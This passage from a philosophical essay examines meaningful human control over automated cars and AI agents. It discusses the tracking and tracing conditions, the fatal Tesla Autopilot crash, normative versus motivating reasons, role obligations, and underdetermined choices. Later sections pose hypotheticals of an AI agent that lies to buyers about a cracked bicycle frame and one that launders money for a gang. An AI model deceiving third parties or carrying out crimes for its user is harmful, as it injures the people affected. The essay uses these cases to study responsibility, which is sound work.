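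They therefore turned to the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe observed in *Intention* (1957) that intentions can be closer to or further from an action. Someone may open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to go to the cinema tonight without having done anything about it yet. Michael Bratman added that intentions for the future usually belong to larger plans, which coordinate what people do over time and with one another. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms can be reasons for action in a similar way, because they too structure more immediate intentions. A single act can therefore have many correct explanations. A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early and to do well at work the next day.

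The scale is continuous, but it can be divided roughly like this:

| Position on the scale | Example | Where the idea comes from | Who typically has such reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most proximal | Brake, steer left | Michon's operational control | Driver |
| | Overtake a lorry | Michon's tactical control | Driver |
| | Get home safely | Michon's strategic control, Bratman's plans | Driver or passenger |
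| Most distal | Obey the speed limit, help accident victims | Raz's norms | Legislature, society |

Distance on the scale combines time and complexity. A proximal reason is usually closer in time to what the system does and explains the behaviour in more detail. A distal reason is more general and is carried out through simpler ones, as a plan to go home is carried out through intentions to turn or change speed. The scale depends on the order of the reasons, not on how long the system takes to respond. A vehicle on Mars might respond to a controller on Earth after a delay of about 14 minutes, but the intention to steer away from a crater would still be more proximal than the plan for the expedition. People can also have a distal reason without any proximal ones, as when a bus passenger plans to reach a certain stop but forms no intentions about when the bus should brake.

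The designers' place on the scale is less clear. Calvert groups them with regulators and society as distal controllers. But suppose a programmer decided years ago that the car should brake whenever an object is less than twenty metres ahead. This reason is much further in time from the braking than the passenger's plan to go home, yet it is as simple and detailed as a driver's wish to brake. It is therefore distal in time but proximal in its simplicity and detail, and the scale has no rule for combining the two measures.

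### What the Tesla failed to follow

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the scale to analyse the fatal Tesla crash in Florida. The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons, since it would have stopped if he had pressed the brake in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to this more distal reason in two ways. It didn't detect the truck, so it could not avoid the collision by itself, and it had not detected earlier that the driver was in no state to intervene. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that it could have slowed down and stopped at the side of the road after he failed to react to its warnings to stay alert.

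According to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the official report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car already had a routine for an unresponsive driver. After a series of warnings, it would stop in its lane and turn on its hazard lights. On the last trip, the driver used Autopilot for 37 of 41 minutes. The car displayed seven visual warnings to hold the wheel and went on to a first warning sound six times, but it never reached the second sound or the stop. Touching the wheel was enough to restart the sequence, and the system detected the driver's hands on it seven times, for a total of 25 seconds.

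So the driver seems to have responded to the requests just enough to keep Autopilot running. The car measured force on the steering wheel as a proxy for attention, much as the wolf-recognition program used snow as a proxy for wolves. A driver holding the wheel is usually giving the road some attention, but this driver could hold it without doing so.

Other people's reasons had even less influence. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to roads with entry and exit ramps. The highway where the driver died was not such a road, but the system worked there anyway. Whatever Tesla's engineers intended, the car did not track this restriction, because its behaviour did not vary with it. About two minutes before the crash, the car let the driver set the speed to 74 miles per hour where the limit was 65. It would have accepted up to 90 on that highway, although on the smaller road earlier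 in the trip it allowed only 5 miles per hour above the limit. So Tesla had already given the law some priority over the driver's wishes, but how much depended on the road.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the car's design allowed a control gap, meaning that people could lack control they ought to have had, whoever was to blame for the result. The driver had stopped acting on his general intention to travel safely, and nothing in the car reliably carried it out for him.

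### Why more automation can mean more control

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that automating a car further, rather than making the driver do more, can help close such a gap by bringing the car under more meaningful human control. A car needs little more than a working pedal to respond to "brake now", but to respond to "get me home safely" it has to detect trucks, detect when the driver is not watching, and find somewhere safe to stop. A car that can do these things follows the driver's reasons more closely, even though the driver does less.

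The conclusion holds only if the automation makes the car more responsive to the relevant reasons. Better software that let a taxi company choose longer, more profitable routes would make the car follow the company's reasons more closely and the passenger's less. The argument also covers only tracking. Extra automation may make a car harder to understand, so that nobody could satisfy the tracing condition.

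Tesla's remedy was partly the reverse of what Mecacci and Santoni de Sio recommend. A software update in September 2016 shortened the time before the first warning. It also disabled automatic steering after three warnings that had reached a certain stage, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Taking automation away from drivers who were misusing it may well have served their distal reason of arriving safely, since a driver who has to steer has to look at the road. So the amount of automation is a poor guide to the amount of control.

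### Two rules

A car that tracks several people's reasons needs some way to choose when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple algorithm as an illustration:

1. Exclude any reason that conflicts with a more distal one, and allow the rest.
2. Of the reasons still allowed, follow the most proximal.

The reasons can be numbered r₁, r₂, …, rₙ from the most proximal to the most distal. Rule 1 allows rᵢ if and only if it conflicts with no rⱼ for which j > i. Under rule 2, the system then follows the allowed reason with the lowest number. No reason is more distal than rₙ, so rule 1 always allows rₙ, and nobody can overrule whoever holds it. In most traffic cases that holder will be the legislature or society. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that this policy favours safety over individual freedom.

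Two invented drivers illustrate the rules. Lucy is going home on a foggy winter night. Her car has an autopilot, but she is nervous about technology and wants to drive herself. The relevant reasons are her intention to steer straight ahead (r₁), her plan to get home safely (r₂) and the traffic laws (r₃). While the road is clear, r₁ conflicts with neither of the others, so rule 1 allows it, rule 2 selects it, and Lucy drives. Then the car detects a wreck in her lane that she can't see. Steering straight ahead now conflicts with getting home safely, so rule 1 excludes r₁. Her plan to get home safely doesn't conflict with the law and is now the most proximal reason left, so the car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around the wreck. Once the car has passed it, Lucy's intentions no longer conflict with anything more distal, so she regains control and pulls over to see what has happened.

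John reaches the same spot on autopilot, listening to jazz after a long day at work. His car steers around the wreck and begins to pull over. He knows he has a duty to help, but he doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. His intention to accelerate (r₁) serves his plan to go straight home (r₂), but both conflict with the legal duty to help accident victims (r₃). Rule 1 excludes r₁ and r₂, which leaves only the duty. The steering wheel and pedals stop working, the car pulls over with its hazard lights on, and a voice orders John to put on a safety vest and offer his help. Meanwhile, the car makes an emergency call.

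Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that designers can build responsiveness to reasons into any part of the wider system, not just the car. They are replying to the doubt that any machine could recognise a duty to rescue, let alone notice that it conflicts with someone's plan. A speed limiter, for example, follows the legislature's reasons without understanding them.

### What changes if the user comes first

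Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that a different policy could give priority to some proximal reasons, and so give users more control. Suppose we reverse the order completely, so that the car responds to a distal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more proximal one. Lucy's intention to steer straight ahead now overrides her plan to get home safely, and she hits the wreck. John drives home. But even a car that put its user first in every conflict could do a good deal for other people. The emergency call still goes out, for example, because it conflicts with nothing John is trying to do.

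A complete reversal is hard to defend, since Lucy would surely want the car to swerve. But the scale omits a difference between her case and John's. Lucy's conflicting reasons are both her own, and the car does what she would have done if she had seen the wreck, whereas John's reasons conflict with a duty that others enforce against him. A designer could give people's own plans priority over their momentary intentions without letting anyone else's reasons override theirs. The car would then save Lucy from the wreck and let John leave. If we think the car should stop John too, we need a further argument, because forcing people to do what they ought to do is different from helping them do what they intend.

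### Problems with the rules

The two rules cause problems even when only one person's reasons are involved. Suppose Lucy is halfway home when she decides to visit a friend and turns left. Her intention to turn left conflicts with her plan to go home, so rule 1 excludes it, unless the car treats the turn as evidence that her plan has changed. In Bratman's account, plans resist revision only "to some extent", and people often revise them by simply doing something else.

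The rules also don't specify how serious a conflict has to be. If the autopilot drives slightly better than Lucy in fog, then from the moment she sets off, her wish to drive conflicts with her plan to get home safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that it might be safer to leave the automated system permanently in control, but they think this would matter only if some more distal reason, such as a government ban, ruled out manual driving. It is not clear why Lucy's own plan to get home safely would not be enough to rule it out. To let her drive, an engineer would have to decide how much extra danger counts as a conflict.

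Chains of conflicts cause another problem. A passenger might want to stop for coffee (r₁) but also plan to reach the airport by six (r₂), which is now possible only by breaking the speed limit (r₃). The limit excludes the plan. But the coffee conflicts with the plan, so rule 1 as written excludes the coffee too, even though the car will not carry out the plan. An easy fix is for the car to start with the most distal reason and work towards the most proximal, counting only conflicts with reasons it has already allowed.

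Bad laws are a more serious problem. Suppose a legislature requires automated cars to lock their doors and deliver critics of the government to the police. The passenger's wish to get out is more proximal than the law, so the car stays locked. One could reply that society's values are more distal than any law, so a value such as freedom of speech would exclude this one. But somebody has to put those values into the software, and a government that passed such a law probably wouldn't let them.

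This objection counts against using distance to decide whom a car should obey, because distance on the scale describes how a reason influences behaviour, not whether the person who has the reason is entitled to prevail. It does not refute the account of control. Like the commander who knowingly launched an unlawful attack, the legislators would control the locked car and be responsible for what it did.

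Good laws can cause problems too, because a fixed ranking leaves no room to weigh one consideration against another. A human driver may briefly cross a solid line to give a wobbling cyclist more space. If the rule about solid lines is more distal than the driver's intention to give the cyclist room, the car will stay in its lane. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) notes that drivers often know what to do in such situations because they interpret the context and weigh competing considerations, and it recommends that automated cars respond to this kind of reasoning. Kozlovski points out, however, that weighing may not settle the choice, because the relevant reasons can underdetermine it.

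### People affected by the system

John's car stops because of the legal duty to rescue, which other people created. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the car as putting the interests of the accident victims before John's will, but the victims' own reasons do not stop it. An injured person's wish for immediate help is as simple and urgent as John's wish to accelerate, so the two reasons are about equally proximal, and the rules do not say which of two equally proximal reasons should prevail. English law imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, so the same car in England would take John home unless its designers had added a moral norm of their own.

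This scheme therefore accounts for the people a system affects only through norms that someone else has made. Such norms often protect them well, and a pedestrian may be safer with a strict law about crossings than with a say in how each car behaves. But the protection depends on whether those who made the norms considered everyone who would be at risk, and some of those people, such as children, cannot vote for the lawmakers who write traffic laws.

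*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) would give affected people a more direct say. In its example of a driverless taxi service, the people who bear the risks include passengers, other road users, residents, and the workers who develop and run the service. The paper says they should have the information and the opportunity to agree to the service's use or opt out. Relevant people nearby should also be able to physically stop or avoid a malfunctioning taxi. If manual override is impossible, the taxi should be able to stop safely by itself.

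The second demand is easier to meet than the first. A passenger can opt out by taking the bus, but a resident can opt out of taxis in their street only by moving house or getting the service banned for everyone. Power to stop the taxi would give affected people some control when it matters most, though someone could also use it to stop one for fun. The paper acknowledges that groups may disagree about what is morally relevant and leaves this for further work.

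Others would involve people before or after the system acts. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends that developers involve users and experts from the conceptual stage, and tell both users and affected people how a system works, what risks it carries and how they can complain. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that a right to complain needs institutional support. Besides records of an AI agent's actions that are open to inspection, affected people need recognised standing to challenge those actions and the resources to do so. A rejected job applicant, for example, would need a body that must hear the complaint, and perhaps expert help to understand the ranking. A successful challenge could change how the software ranks later applicants, though it would come too late to make the software respond to this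 applicant's reasons in the original ranking.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that a vehicle under meaningful human control should respond to some distal reasons of its driver and some of other people in society. They do not claim to have settled whose reasons should prevail. They say that their rules illustrate one policy among several, and that they are not campaigning for cars that give priority to accident victims. Reasonable people and policymakers may disagree about which reasons a vehicle should follow, because the question is normative.

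This is a fair reply, but it limits what the scale can do. The scale was meant to keep designers from choosing reasons arbitrarily, and it does require them to list the reasons and say whom the car will favour in each conflict. The choice still needs a justification, which distance on the scale cannot provide. For conflicts like Lucy's, the person's own considered plans are a plausible justification. For conflicts between people, someone must show that the legislature, the company or the pedestrian has the authority to decide.

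John does not fit neatly into either group. He knew he ought to stop, so one could say the car followed one of his own reasons, even though that reason did not motivate him.

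## Should the system follow what people want or what they have reason to do?

When John reached the wreck, he wanted to go home, but he had good reason to stop, because someone might have been hurt. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which are the considerations people act on, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on them. The tracking condition requires a system to follow the relevant human reasons but doesn't specify which kind. Veluwenkamp argues that it must mean normative reasons, and that this creates a problem for the account as its defenders present it.

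### Alida's umbrella

In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it is going to rain. On an influential view that goes back to Donald Davidson, her motivating reason consists of her belief that it will rain and her desire to stay dry. On the most common view, a normative reason is a fact. If the sky stays clear all day, Alida had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. When nothing goes wrong, the two match, because it really is going to rain and that is why she takes the umbrella.

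A front door that reminded Alida to take her umbrella whenever she expected rain would follow her motivating reasons. A door that reminded her whenever a reliable forecast predicted rain would come closer to following her normative reasons.

Motivating and normative reasons can both occur anywhere on the proximity scale, from proximal to distal. A driver may turn right because she believes this is her exit, a proximal reason, and because she believes an early night will help her at work tomorrow, a distal one. She could be wrong about either, since the exit may be closed or tomorrow may be a public holiday.

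Most attempts to put the tracking condition into practice have relied on motives. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale ranks intentions and plans, which strictly speaking are not reasons. People form them based on reasons, and sometimes based on mistakes. Lucy intended to steer straight ahead because she believed her lane was clear, but the wreck gave her a normative reason to swerve. The two rules gave the right result by ranking her plan to get home safely above her intention to steer. A simpler explanation is that she was mistaken about the road, while the car's information about it was correct. Looking at normative reasons also allows her detour to visit a friend, which the rules excluded, if the visit is a good idea, because her earlier plan to go home is then no reason against it.

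### What addiction shows about control

Veluwenkamp's main argument starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which is meant to separate people who control what they do from people who don't. A woman with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. If responding to motives were enough, she would be in control, but she isn't, because she cannot act on her good reasons to stop, such as the better life she would lead. Someone under hypnosis also acts on beliefs and desires without being in control. Responsibility must therefore require responsiveness to normative reasons, and an account of machines that borrows its plausibility from this theory has to use "responsiveness" in the same sense.

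This argument is convincing when applied to people. People act on their motivating reasons by definition, so a test of whether they respond to those reasons would exclude nobody. But a machine can fail to follow its user's motives, as a car with broken brakes does, so the same test would exclude some machines. If a driver responds well to the road and the car responds well to the driver, the two together respond to good reasons. They may not do so when the person is mistaken, as Lucy was, or compelled.

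The commander who knowingly launched an unlawful attack is a harder case for Veluwenkamp. She had decisive reason not to attack, so if control required the weapon to do what there was most reason to do, she would not have been in control and would have an excuse for a war crime. Fischer and Ravizza avoid this result for individuals by requiring only the capacity to respond to reasons. A thief who could have responded to the reasons against stealing had guidance control when he stole. If the tracking condition is to help make people responsible, it must also require only this capacity. The commander and weapon together had it, because she could have chosen not to launch the weapon.

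Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, deny that normative reasons are so independent of motives. On their view, people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about, so a thoroughly selfish John might have had no reason to stop. Others in this tradition appeal to the motives that everyone would have under ideal conditions. Veluwenkamp points out that even on this view, a system should follow those ideal motives rather than people's actual ones.

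### The gambler

Kozlovski objects that a car following only normative reasons might refuse too many requests. It should clearly refuse if a passenger tells it to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. But if a gambling addict asks to go to a casino to gamble away their child's college fund, Kozlovski thinks it would be wrong for the car to ignore the request, even though the decision is terrible.

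He suggests a remedy that uses an idea from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. Engineers already specify the conditions in which an automated car is designed to drive, such as certain roads or weather. They could also specify which moral considerations it should take into account. For example, the car might have to stay off lawns except in an emergency but never evaluate a passenger's choice of destination, so it would avoid the flowers and still drive to the casino.

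There are good reasons to treat the two requests differently. The car itself would crush the flowers, whereas the gambler can still turn back at the casino door. The car's cameras can also detect a flower bed, but assessing the casino trip would require information about the passenger's addiction, savings and child, and few people would want a taxi to have such information about them.

None of this means that the car should follow motives instead. The gambler has good reason to stay at home, but it does not follow that the taxi company has good reason to keep them there. The company has reason to respect its passengers' choices, and this is a normative reason too. A car that followed it would usually go where its passengers asked, because the request itself counts in favour of going. (The addiction muddies the example, since on Veluwenkamp's account an irresistible desire is exactly what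 deprives a person of control. The case for obeying is clearer if the passenger is merely bad with money.)

This reply to Kozlovski depends on distinguishing the gambler's reasons from the company's. According to Veluwenkamp, on some moral theories reasons can't be sorted by owner in the way the tracking condition seems to require.

### When everyone has the same reasons

Thomas Nagel distinguished reasons that belong to a particular person from reasons that hold for everyone alike, and Derek Parfit named them agent-relative and agent-neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a phone call that would make a friend happy. Let p be any person and A any action. The reason to call could come from either of these principles:

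- **Agent-neutral:** if A will make someone happy, then p has reason to promote A.
- **Agent-relative:** if A will make p's friend happy, then p has reason to promote A.

Under the agent-neutral principle, you have just as much reason to call a stranger as a friend if both would enjoy it equally. The condition in the agent-relative principle refers to p, the person who has the reason, so the principle can give you a reason to call your friend that other people don't have.

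Classical utilitarians hold that everyone ought to do whatever produces the most happiness, no matter whose it is. On this theory all moral reasons are agent-neutral. You should visit your mother if nothing else you could do would create more happiness, but if someone else's mother is lonelier, perhaps you should visit her instead. Many opponents of utilitarianism think some reasons are agent-relative. They hold, for instance, that you have reason not to steal even if your theft would prevent two thefts by other people.

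Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this part.

It follows that the account is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral, including classical utilitarianism.

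In support of premise 1, Veluwenkamp points out that someone may be responsible for a harm even though we cannot find out who. A useful account of control should help both with cases where no one is responsible and with cases where we cannot identify the person who is. Suppose we said that a weapon was under control if it always chose the option with the fewest casualties. If it then killed someone unjustly, this standard would give us no way to tell who should answer for the death.

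Later work gives some reason to doubt this premise. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the concept of a responsibility gap is incoherent and distracts from control gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". If the problems are this separate, one account of control may not have to solve both. But Sparrow objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that nobody could justly bear responsibility for the deaths, so an account meant to answer him needs to say who does.

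Premise 2 matches what defenders of the account have written. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying whose reasons a system follows helps to determine who controls it. Calvert and colleagues wrote in 2018 that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. The idea is attractive because it can connect a person to an outcome they did not directly cause.

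To see why Veluwenkamp accepts premise 3, suppose utilitarianism is true and a car brakes too late to avoid a cyclist. Earlier braking would have spared the cyclist, and that fact gave everyone, including the passenger and the designer, a reason to want it. We cannot identify the responsible person by asking whose reason it was, because it was everyone's. Motivating reasons do not cause this problem, since a belief or desire always belongs to a particular person.

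A utilitarian can still distinguish these people by what they were able to do. Perhaps only the designer could have fitted a better sensor, and only the passenger could have pressed the stop button. But this identifies the responsible person by their abilities and position rather than by tracking, so it supports Veluwenkamp's premise. Theories that recognise some agent-relative reasons have the same problem to a lesser degree, because many of them also treat the reason to prevent an injury, which matters in most accidents, as agent-neutral.

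### Three ways out

Defenders of the account could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, and many already write as if reasons belonged to particular people. Veluwenkamp considers this a drawback because it would rule out moral theories that many philosophers and other people accept. Engineers would also need a refutation of utilitarianism before they could apply a standard for safe cars, which would be strange.

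Defenders of the account could instead go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone. The account would then lose the support of theories about individual responsibility, and they would need another explanation of why a person is responsible for what a machine does when it follows that person's motives. The addict is not responsible for her behaviour, even though it follows her motives perfectly.

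Veluwenkamp prefers to give up premise 2. Tracking would then require only that a system follow the relevant normative reasons and facts, whether or not the reasons belong to anyone in particular. The tracing condition alone would settle who is responsible. This view easily explains why the unlawful commander is responsible. Her weapon fails to follow good reasons, but the attack traces back to her because she understood the weapon and her own responsibility.

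Under Veluwenkamp's proposal, tracking no longer has much to do with human control. Kozlovski describes it as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right reasons or values. A machine that always did the right thing would meet the tracking condition even if nobody could stop or redirect it. All the control would then have to come from the tracing condition. But as written, someone with no power over the system can meet that condition, such as the safety engineer who begged her employer not to release a car. Veluwenkamp's proposal is the best of the three, but it works only if the tracing condition also requires that the responsible person be able to act on what they know.

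### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues accept that systems should follow normative reasons but try to keep the link between tracking and responsibility. They imagine the head of a research group who uses an AI agent to answer her mail and arrange her meetings. She is the agent's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. As a supervisor, she has reason to make time for her students. As a member of her institution, she has reason to keep unpublished work confidential. These reasons are normative because they apply to her even when she doesn't feel like following them. But they depend on the positions she holds, so a colleague in another department has no duty to supervise these students.

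Baum and colleagues conclude that the reasons a supervisor writes into the agent's instructions beforehand are "agent-relative by construction". Confidentiality may ultimately rest on reasons that everyone shares, but it enters her instructions because of her role. If the agent follows the reasons she has as a supervisor, we can identify her as the person responsible.

Roles also help determine what people have reason to do. The principal's institution already has a confidentiality rule, so she doesn't have to invent one. But her roles may conflict, for example when a student urgently needs her on the day a funder expects a report. She may also hold herself to a stricter standard of confidentiality than her institution requires, and must then decide which standard the agent should follow.

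This is a good answer for the research group, though a utilitarian could give much the same answer without treating agent-relative reasons as fundamental. Students probably do better when each has a supervisor who is expected to look after them, so it makes sense to assign the job to one person and hold her accountable for it. We can then tell who is responsible from the role, and the agent's responsiveness to her reasons adds little.

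Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their reply covers only systems with a principal whose roles supply the reasons. They defer cases in which several people share oversight or the principal is an institution. Their reply therefore excludes many of the most important systems. A driverless taxi, for example, acts partly for its passenger and partly for the company, which is an institution.

### People with no role, or a bad one

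Some people who use AI agents have no role relevant to the task. Suppose a man asks an agent to sell his bicycle, and it tells buyers that the cracked frame is sound. He is not a dealer and belongs to no profession with rules about honesty. We could call "seller" or "user" a role, but then anyone who starts an agent has one, and the role no longer explains why he should be honest. Most people would say he has a reason not to deceive buyers simply because deceiving them is wrong. If this is an agent-relative reason not to deceive anyone himself, he has it without needing a role. If it is a utilitarian reason to reduce deception in general, everyone has it, and Veluwenkamp's problem returns.

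Another difficulty concerns people who did not choose their role. Baum and colleagues rely on Michael Hardimon, who holds that a role such as sister or citizen can carry obligations even if the person in it never agreed to them. Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, defends a version of the view that Hardimon rejects. In its simplest form, this view holds that people have only the institutional obligations they freely promised or contracted to perform, and that roles imposed on them have no moral force. Hardimon's position is more plausible for a sister than for a junior employee whose company names her the "human overseer" of its hiring software without asking her. If the simplest form of the opposing view is right, the company may have given her no new obligations.

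Moreau, in *Objectionable Obligations*, discusses people who have a real obligation but can fairly object to it because it grew out of an injustice. Suppose a family leaves all the care of an elderly father to one daughter, who uses an AI agent to manage his appointments. The agent should follow her reasons as his carer. But if it misses an appointment, her brothers should not escape criticism just because it was meant to follow her reasons.

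Bad roles need more care, because an employer's demands may differ from what the role requires. In *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, Collins describes a financial adviser who can pass her probation only by steering customers into high-risk investments. Collins calls this requirement an imposed demand. The fundamental demand of her role is to give sound advice, because the bank's purpose is to provide satisfactory financial services. In her circumstances, this gives rise to a derived demand to challenge the sales policy. An AI agent working for her should therefore follow her reason to give sound advice, even if the bank tells it to sell those investments in every document it receives. But someone must first recognise that the bank's demand conflicts with the role's, and an adviser on probation may not feel free to say so in the agent's instructions.

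Collins extends this approach to firms that exist only to make a profit. A company capable of moral reasoning must respect moral limits on how it pursues profit, and so must the people who work for it. Some organisations, perhaps including criminal ones, may be incapable of moral reasoning, and Collins doubts that people in them have any reason to perform their roles.

This leaves Baum and colleagues with an awkward case, in which a gang's accountant tells an AI agent to launder money and it does so efficiently. Her role gives her no normative reason to do this, so the agent is not following any role-based reason of hers. If a utilitarian is right that everyone shares the reasons against laundering, the agent's failure to follow them does not distinguish her from anyone else either. We know she is responsible because she gave the order, understood what the agent would do and could have refused,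 all of which fall under the tracing condition.

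## What if the reasons do not settle what to do?

Even if everyone agrees on whose reasons a system should follow, and on which of those reasons are good, the reasons may not settle what the system should do. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. It occurs when the reasons make neither of two options better than the other, but do not make them equally good either. Two systems could then do opposite things while responding equally well to the relevant reasons.

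In Joseph Raz's standard example, someone has to choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, and neither is better. Raz thought nobody could seriously suggest that the two had exactly the same value. He also thought such choices were normal, since people usually have several options they could reasonably take or pass up.

### Why this is not a tie

Philosophers use a small-improvement test to distinguish these cases from ties. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets out the argument in steps, which for Raz's two careers would be:

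1. The clarinet career is neither better nor worse than the legal career.
2. The same clarinet career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original clarinet career.
3. The better-paid clarinet career is still not better than the legal career.
4. If the original two careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the better-paid clarinet career would be better than law. It isn't, so they are not equally good.

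In a real tie, the extra money would settle the choice. If two orchestras offered the clarinettist identical jobs, another £100 a year from one would be enough reason to choose it.

Perhaps one career is better and the person doesn't know which. Chang replies with a choice in which the chooser's own judgement is final: whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to you right now. Adding whipped cream may improve the pie without making it tastier to you than the sorbet, and there is no hidden fact about which tastes better. Careers involve more guesswork than desserts, so ignorance surely plays some part there. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) notes that a minority of philosophers think ignorance explains all such cases. If they are right, a machine with enough information could always find the better option, whereas on Chang's view more information will sometimes make no difference.

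### What the existing proposals leave open

Veluwenkamp's proposal to track only normative reasons does not help, because the reasons for law and for the clarinet are normative already.

Another proposal is the one that would let a car avoid the neighbour's flowers but still drive the gambler to the casino. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call such a set of limits a moral operational design domain, which covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A person can injure someone with a hammer, for example, but ought to use it on nails. This domain is the first of four properties they propose for systems under meaningful human control:

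- The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, and the AI stays within it.
- The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations. A driver should not believe, for instance, that the car is watching for cyclists when it isn't.
- A person's responsibility is in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to those of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

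The third property would protect the safety engineer who met the tracing condition but could not stop her employer from releasing a car. Kozlovski points out that the first property does not determine what a system should do when the reasons within its domain do not settle the matter, and neither do the other three. A very narrow domain could avoid the problem, but it would exclude most of the relevant reasons, as it would if hiring software considered only typing speed.

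Kozlovski finds Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's ranking of reasons by distance more promising at first, because giving each reason a numerical score would always produce a winner or a tie. But the scores would need a common unit, and there may not be one. He imagines an officer deciding how to respond to soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages. Negotiating might reconcile the soldiers, while punishing them might deter others from mutiny. Kozlovski thinks it absurd to suppose a program could calculate the ideal response by giving each consideration a precise weight.

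This criticism is partly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, whose two rules only need reasons to be ranked by distance, not scored. But the rules do not choose between equally distant reasons, and reconciliation and deterrence may be equally distant. When the distances differ, the rules choose on grounds unrelated to the merits of negotiating or punishing.

### Two applicants

Much of today's software would not detect this problem. Wang explains that a system with several objectives often weights each one, adds up the weighted scores and takes the option with the best total. Any two totals are either equal or unequal, so the software can find a winner or a tie but never underdetermination.

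Suppose a school is hiring a physics teacher. Ines scores 9 out of 10 for knowledge of physics and 6 for managing a class, and Paul scores 6 and 9. A short course would raise Ines's score for managing a class to 6.2, and a year's training would raise it to 7.5. These invented figures give the following totals:

| Weight on physics | Paul | Ines now | Ines after the course | Ines after the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
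| 40% | 7.80 | 7.20 | 7.32 | 8.10 |
| 50% | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.60 | 8.25 |
| 60% | 7.20 | 7.80 | 7.88 | 8.40 |

With equal weights, the software scores Ines and Paul as tied, so the short course is enough to rank Ines first. But the head teacher may reasonably think that the course makes Ines a slightly stronger candidate without making her a better choice than Paul.

Wang suggests running several permissible weightings and reporting a preference only if they all produce the same winner. The three weightings in the table produce different winners both before and after the short course, so this method passes the small-improvement test. After the year's training, Ines wins on all three. Wang argues that there may be no correct weighting, even for someone who knows everything about both applicants, so the weightings are not guesses at one.

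Somebody still has to choose the range, and it is not obvious why 40 per cent should be permissible when 39 is not. The scores out of ten also depend on the sort of unit that Kozlovski doubts. Wang proposes the method only as a concept and does not test whether it is technically feasible. Even so, a rough warning that the choice is close would be more useful to the head teacher than a total that does not show this.

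A simpler method would list every applicant whom nobody else matches or beats on both scores. But someone who scored 9.1 for physics and 0 for managing a class would also make this list, and the choice between that person and Paul is not hard.

Language models can write fluently about why a choice is difficult, but they are unreliable at recognising when a problem about preferences has no determinate answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested leading models on problems that had a determinate answer and problems that did not, either because information was missing or because no valid solution existed. The models systematically failed to tell the two kinds apart. The data that developers use to align AI systems may not help those systems recognise hard choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,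 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who provide the data must generally say which of two options they prefer and cannot answer that the two are incomparable.

### Sharper standards and commitments

Some philosophers think that when reasons don't settle a choice, it is because the standard of comparison is vague. Their remedy, called precisification, is to adopt one legitimate, more exact version of the standard. For example, "a better physics teacher" might mean better for the exam classes or better for the whole school. Once the school adopts one meaning, it may have its answer, although the choice of meaning is arbitrary.

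Chang rejects this diagnosis. She thinks that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options on a par are comparable and differ in value, but the difference favours neither. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang claims that tossing a coin is always permissible when the problem is uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but that being on a par never by itself makes it permissible.

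When reasons don't settle a choice, people can commit themselves to an option. Someone choosing between philosophy and law might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. In Chang's view, this creates a new reason, which may make philosophy the option they have most reason to choose. They might also drift into law because it would please their parents, which is not irrational but involves no commitment. Reasons that don't depend on the will limit what a commitment can do, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it.

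Wang seems right that there is nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Chang's view is more convincing for careers, where the choice helps shape who someone becomes. It fits the school less well, because a commitment in her sense need not depend on what you did before and does not bind you afterwards. The head teacher could commit to knowledge of physics on Monday and to managing a class on Tuesday, and applicants rejected on either day could fairly complain. An institution that makes many similar decisions about other people does better to adopt and publish a more exact standard in advance, even if a different standard would have been just as reasonable.

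### Who should choose

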